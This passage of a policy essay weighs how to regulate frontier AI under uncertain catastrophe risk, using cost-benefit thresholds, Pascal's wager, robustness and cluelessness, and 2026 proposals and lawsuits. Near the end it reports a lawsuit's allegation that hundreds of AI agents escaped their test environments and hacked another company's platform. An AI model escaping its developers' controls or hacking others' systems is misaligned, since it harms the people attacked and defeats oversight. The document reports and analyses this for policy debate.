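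The reader who challenged Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk wrote that uncertainty "cuts both ways". The reader agreed that policies should do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, but wanted the same to be true if the risk is high.

A presumption of freedom works best when the people who take a risk are the ones who bear it. When an activity endangers others, the law often reverses the burden of proof. Drug companies, for example, have to provide evidence that a new medicine is safe before they sell it. The case for reversing the burden is stronger for an AI system that could design its own successor than for one that drafts emails. Nobody can prove that a new technology will never cause a catastrophe, so anyone who wants AI companies to prove safety also has to say which results would be enough. Drug regulators do this by requiring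 trials that meet a stated standard.

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky examined a different burden, how much evidence it takes to make a surprising claim believable. He thinks people who call a forecast "too wild" usually have a simple comparison in mind, such as the huge number of startups that never become the next Google. The comparison gives a starting probability, which the evidence then has to raise.

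One report Karnofsky uses ignored nearly everything about AI except how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much they had invested, and that they hadn't succeeded. It gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. Karnofsky's own estimate, for AI that could automate scientific progress, was about two in three. To move from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 2 to 1, he needed evidence eight times as likely in a world where such AI was coming as in one where it wasn't. He concluded that this burden of proof was not enormous.

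Other starting points are much less favourable to Karnofsky. He also gave at least a 15% chance that this century is the most important in history. If the starting probability is one in a thousand, a figure he considers reasonable, the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 176. How much evidence he needs therefore depends on the choice of reference class, which people can dispute. His argument also concerns when AI will transform the world. Somebody who proved him right about that would still have to explain to the public why a particular law would help.

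### A threshold example

Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. On a simple comparison, it is worth adopting if

cost < 0.1 × risk,

where the cost is a share of the loss that extinction would bring. If the risk lies between 0.38% and 3%, the superforecasters' and AI experts' medians in the XPT, the benefit lies between 0.038% and 0.3% of that loss.

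| Cost of the measure | Risk at which it breaks even | If the risk is between 0.38% and 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | Worth adopting throughout |
| 0.1% | 1% | Depends on the risk |
| 0.5% | 5% | Not worth adopting anywhere in the range |

People who disagree about the risk can still agree on whether to take the cheapest and the most expensive measures, so they only have to settle their dispute to decide on the one in the middle.

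The downsides of these measures are larger than they look. If the loss is the deaths of the eight billion people now alive, 0.02% of it is 1.6 million deaths, 0.1% is 8 million and 0.5% is 40 million. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so delaying a cure for every cancer by two months would be roughly as bad as the smallest of these downsides, and delaying it by four years would be as bad as the largest.

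That calculation assumes that AI would find the cure. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. If he is right, even a short slowdown could lead to many deaths. But anyone who uses those deaths as an argument against a slowdown is relying on a forecast of abundance, which needs as much support as a forecast of doom.

The results also depend on the chosen range. A quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, which would make even the most expensive measure worthwhile. Many superforecasters put it so close to zero that even the cheapest measure wouldn't be worthwhile. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. If doom meant extinction by 2100, the most expensive measure's benefit would be three times its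 cost.

The assumption that the measure removes a tenth of the risk matters just as much. If it removed only a twentieth, the benefit at the low end would be 0.019%, and the cheapest measure would narrowly fail. Most policies proposed for superintelligence are untried, so their effects may be even harder to estimate than the risk.

The example leaves out side effects. A strict law in one country could give the lead to less careful developers elsewhere, or delay AI tools that defend against attacks. The example also leaves out who bears the burden. A burden that looks small for humanity as a whole could bankrupt a few companies or leave some patients without treatment.

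Finally, it leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.38% or 3%, and the measure removes a tenth of it at a cost of 0.1%. Adopting the measure now has an average benefit of 0.169%, or 0.069% after the cost. If research will reveal the true risk in a year, the government could wait and adopt the measure only if the risk is 3%. If the delay loses a tenth of the benefit, waiting is worth more, at 0.085% on average (half of 0.27% − 0.1%). If the delay loses a third, waiting is worth only 0.05%, and acting now is better. Waiting is the better choice only if the delay loses less than about a fifth of the benefit, the research settles the question, and the government acts on the answer.

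### Pascal's wager

The calculation above counts only people alive today. Some people also count everyone who might be born in the future and treat extinction as almost infinitely bad. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this repeats Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational, because the reward for belief and the punishment for disbelief are infinite.

If extinction is an infinite loss, any chance of preventing it has infinite expected value, so a one-in-a-trillion chance counts for as much as a certainty. This reasoning can't guide action, because a ban on AI might prevent extinction but also has some tiny chance of causing it, perhaps by depriving people of a tool that would have stopped a plague. Banning AI and allowing it then both have infinite expected benefits and infinite expected losses.

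Very large finite numbers cause a milder version of the problem. If someone expects ten quadrillion future people, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives on average. They could use this to justify almost any project, since nobody can show that a project doesn't reduce the risk by that much.

The warning about Pascal's reasoning is much weaker against a risk of 1%. Homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. Narayanan and Kapoor's real objection to a 1% estimate is that it has no sound basis, which would matter even if the stakes were modest. A forecaster can answer that objection by showing how the harm would come about and what supports each step. To answer the objection about Pascal's reasoning, she can check whether her recommendation still holds when she counts only people now alive.

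### Robust policies

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. In the broader sense, a policy is robust if it does acceptably well under every forecast that people can't rule out. Protecting AI models from theft is a good candidate, since it would hinder criminals and spies even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

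The best argument for robust policies is that people can support them without agreeing about the future. Someone who expects doom and someone who expects continuity can both vote for the same security rules, and the government can justify those rules to the public with ordinary evidence about theft.

The best argument against them is that "robust" has several meanings, and the choice of meaning can matter more than the evidence. Suppose a government can do nothing, adopt the cheapest measure from the threshold example, or adopt a strong measure that costs 0.5% and removes half the risk. The table shows the cost of each option plus the expected loss from the remaining risk. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for that level of risk.

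| | Total if the risk is 0.38% | Total if the risk is 3% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.38% | 3.00% | 1.00% |
| Cheap measure | 0.36% | 2.72% | 0.72% |
| Strong measure | 0.69% | 2.00% | 0.33% |

The cheap measure is the only one that is better than doing nothing in both cases. But a government that wanted to avoid the largest possible mistake would choose the strong measure. If the top of the range were 1.5% instead of 3%, the cheap measure would be the best choice by both standards. Calling a policy robust therefore doesn't avoid the dispute about the risk, because people still have to decide which forecasts to rule out.

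Narayanan and Kapoor's version is stricter still, because it requires a measure to be worthwhile even if the risk is zero. It would exclude any precaution, however inexpensive, that is useful only against a catastrophe. It would also exclude a sprinkler system, which does nothing for a building that never catches fire.

### Cluelessness

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can tell whether an act will do more good than harm in the long run, a problem they call cluelessness. In a well-known example James Lenman gave in 2000, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. No one could have judged the act by its total consequences.

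A common reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than a saint, so he could ignore both. In 2016, Hilary Greaves accepted this for simple cases but argued that in others, people have real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. AI policy looks like a harder case of this kind. Slowing American companies could give safety researchers more time, or it could help a government that uses AI to entrench its power. These possibilities have different causes, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

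Suppose a law would save 1,000 lives this decade, and its later effects could be anything from a million lives lost to a million saved. If a forecaster treats gains and losses as equally likely, the law saves 1,000 lives on average. If she can't defend that assumption, the 1,000 lives hardly narrow the range of outcomes, so she doesn't know whether the law is good. The strongest case for taking cluelessness seriously is that people may understand an action's most important effects the least.

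Cluelessness is a seriously limited guide to action, though, because it applies equally to every option. A government that doesn't know the long-run effects of restricting companies doesn't know those of leaving them alone either, so it can't use cluelessness to argue for leaving them alone. It still has to choose, and nearer effects are the ones it can estimate and explain to the public. Preventing extinction may be a partial exception, because it leaves later generations able to correct mistakes. That is a reason to think prevention good, though not a conclusive one for anyone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness.

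### What people asked for in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes a "real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The Decoder notes that they didn't ask for a stop or a pause, and that they disagree among themselves.

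They can justify their request without predicting doom if there is a realistic chance of dangerous acceleration and evidence that the tools would take too long to build once the danger was obvious. People buy fire extinguishers for similar reasons. Besides costing money, however, the tools carry a risk, because a government could later use them for other purposes.

In a September statement, the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws went further, calling coordinated slowing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). To support that claim, they would have to show that better testing, stronger security and legal liability would probably all fail.

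In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators inside companies. The law would also make companies wait before using a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the wait as 60 to 90 days and adds that Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or releases.

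These measures can be justified without claiming that AI will probably kill everyone. The testing rules require only evidence that models can cause serious harm and that companies sometimes miss the signs. The waiting period also depends on the claim that AI could improve itself faster than people can test it. The power to block a model also requires a reliable way to tell which models are dangerous.

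Amodei relies on a more sweeping forecast when he rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that people can build AI safely, and that good choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. That is a fair objection to his rejection of a pause, because a 90-day wait won't help much if AI can't be made safe, but it doesn't undermine the case for testing.

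On the same day, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. VandeHei and Allen quote their warning that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control". Permanent limits would need a much broader theory to justify them than Amodei's proposals do, because the theory would have to hold even for superintelligences that want exactly what people want.

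David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules that suit them. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but developers of small custom models can't. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he objects that the proposed threshold is about 100 times below the amount of computation used for leading models. This criticism doesn't depend on a forecast about humanity, and legislators could meet much of it by raising the threshold. They would then have to consider VandeHei and Allen's point that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which people can download and strip of safeguards.

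Sacks's alternative does depend on a forecast that AI catastrophes are very unlikely. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability, rather than official approval, to keep companies careful. Liability works well for harms that companies can pay for afterwards, but badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or kill the people entitled to sue. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks suggests that the fears are overblown and "becoming a panic". Amodei wants liability as well as regulation.

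In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, a question no forecast can answer. He notes that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Even if Amodei is right about the danger, that doesn't give him the authority to set the pace for everyone else.

On 12 November four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that the nonprofits accuse the companies of breaking a California unfair-competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems. The nonprofits begin their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable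 Education Fund, 2026) with incidents, alleging, for example, that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked another company's platform.

The plaintiffs then cite the companies' leaders. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. These remarks are good evidence that the companies knew people took the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Altman added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes well short of extinction, and the plaintiffs give no period for his estimate. Warnings about AI's power can also attract investors, so these remarks may not deserve the trust that courts often give to statements against the speaker's interest.

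Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful. Two are deploying systems that hack other people's computers and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, and the plaintiffs could support those charges with incidents and tests. Another is developing AGI or superintelligence at all. To show that this is too dangerous under any safeguards, they would need something close to the sweeping claim that no company can do it safely. They need a similar claim to justify a complete freeze, because otherwise the judge could forbid only the dangerous practices. Public Citizen, one of the plaintiffs, mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction in the headline of its *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

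Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. These companies now have to defend themselves in court both for continuing AI development and for allegedly slowing it.
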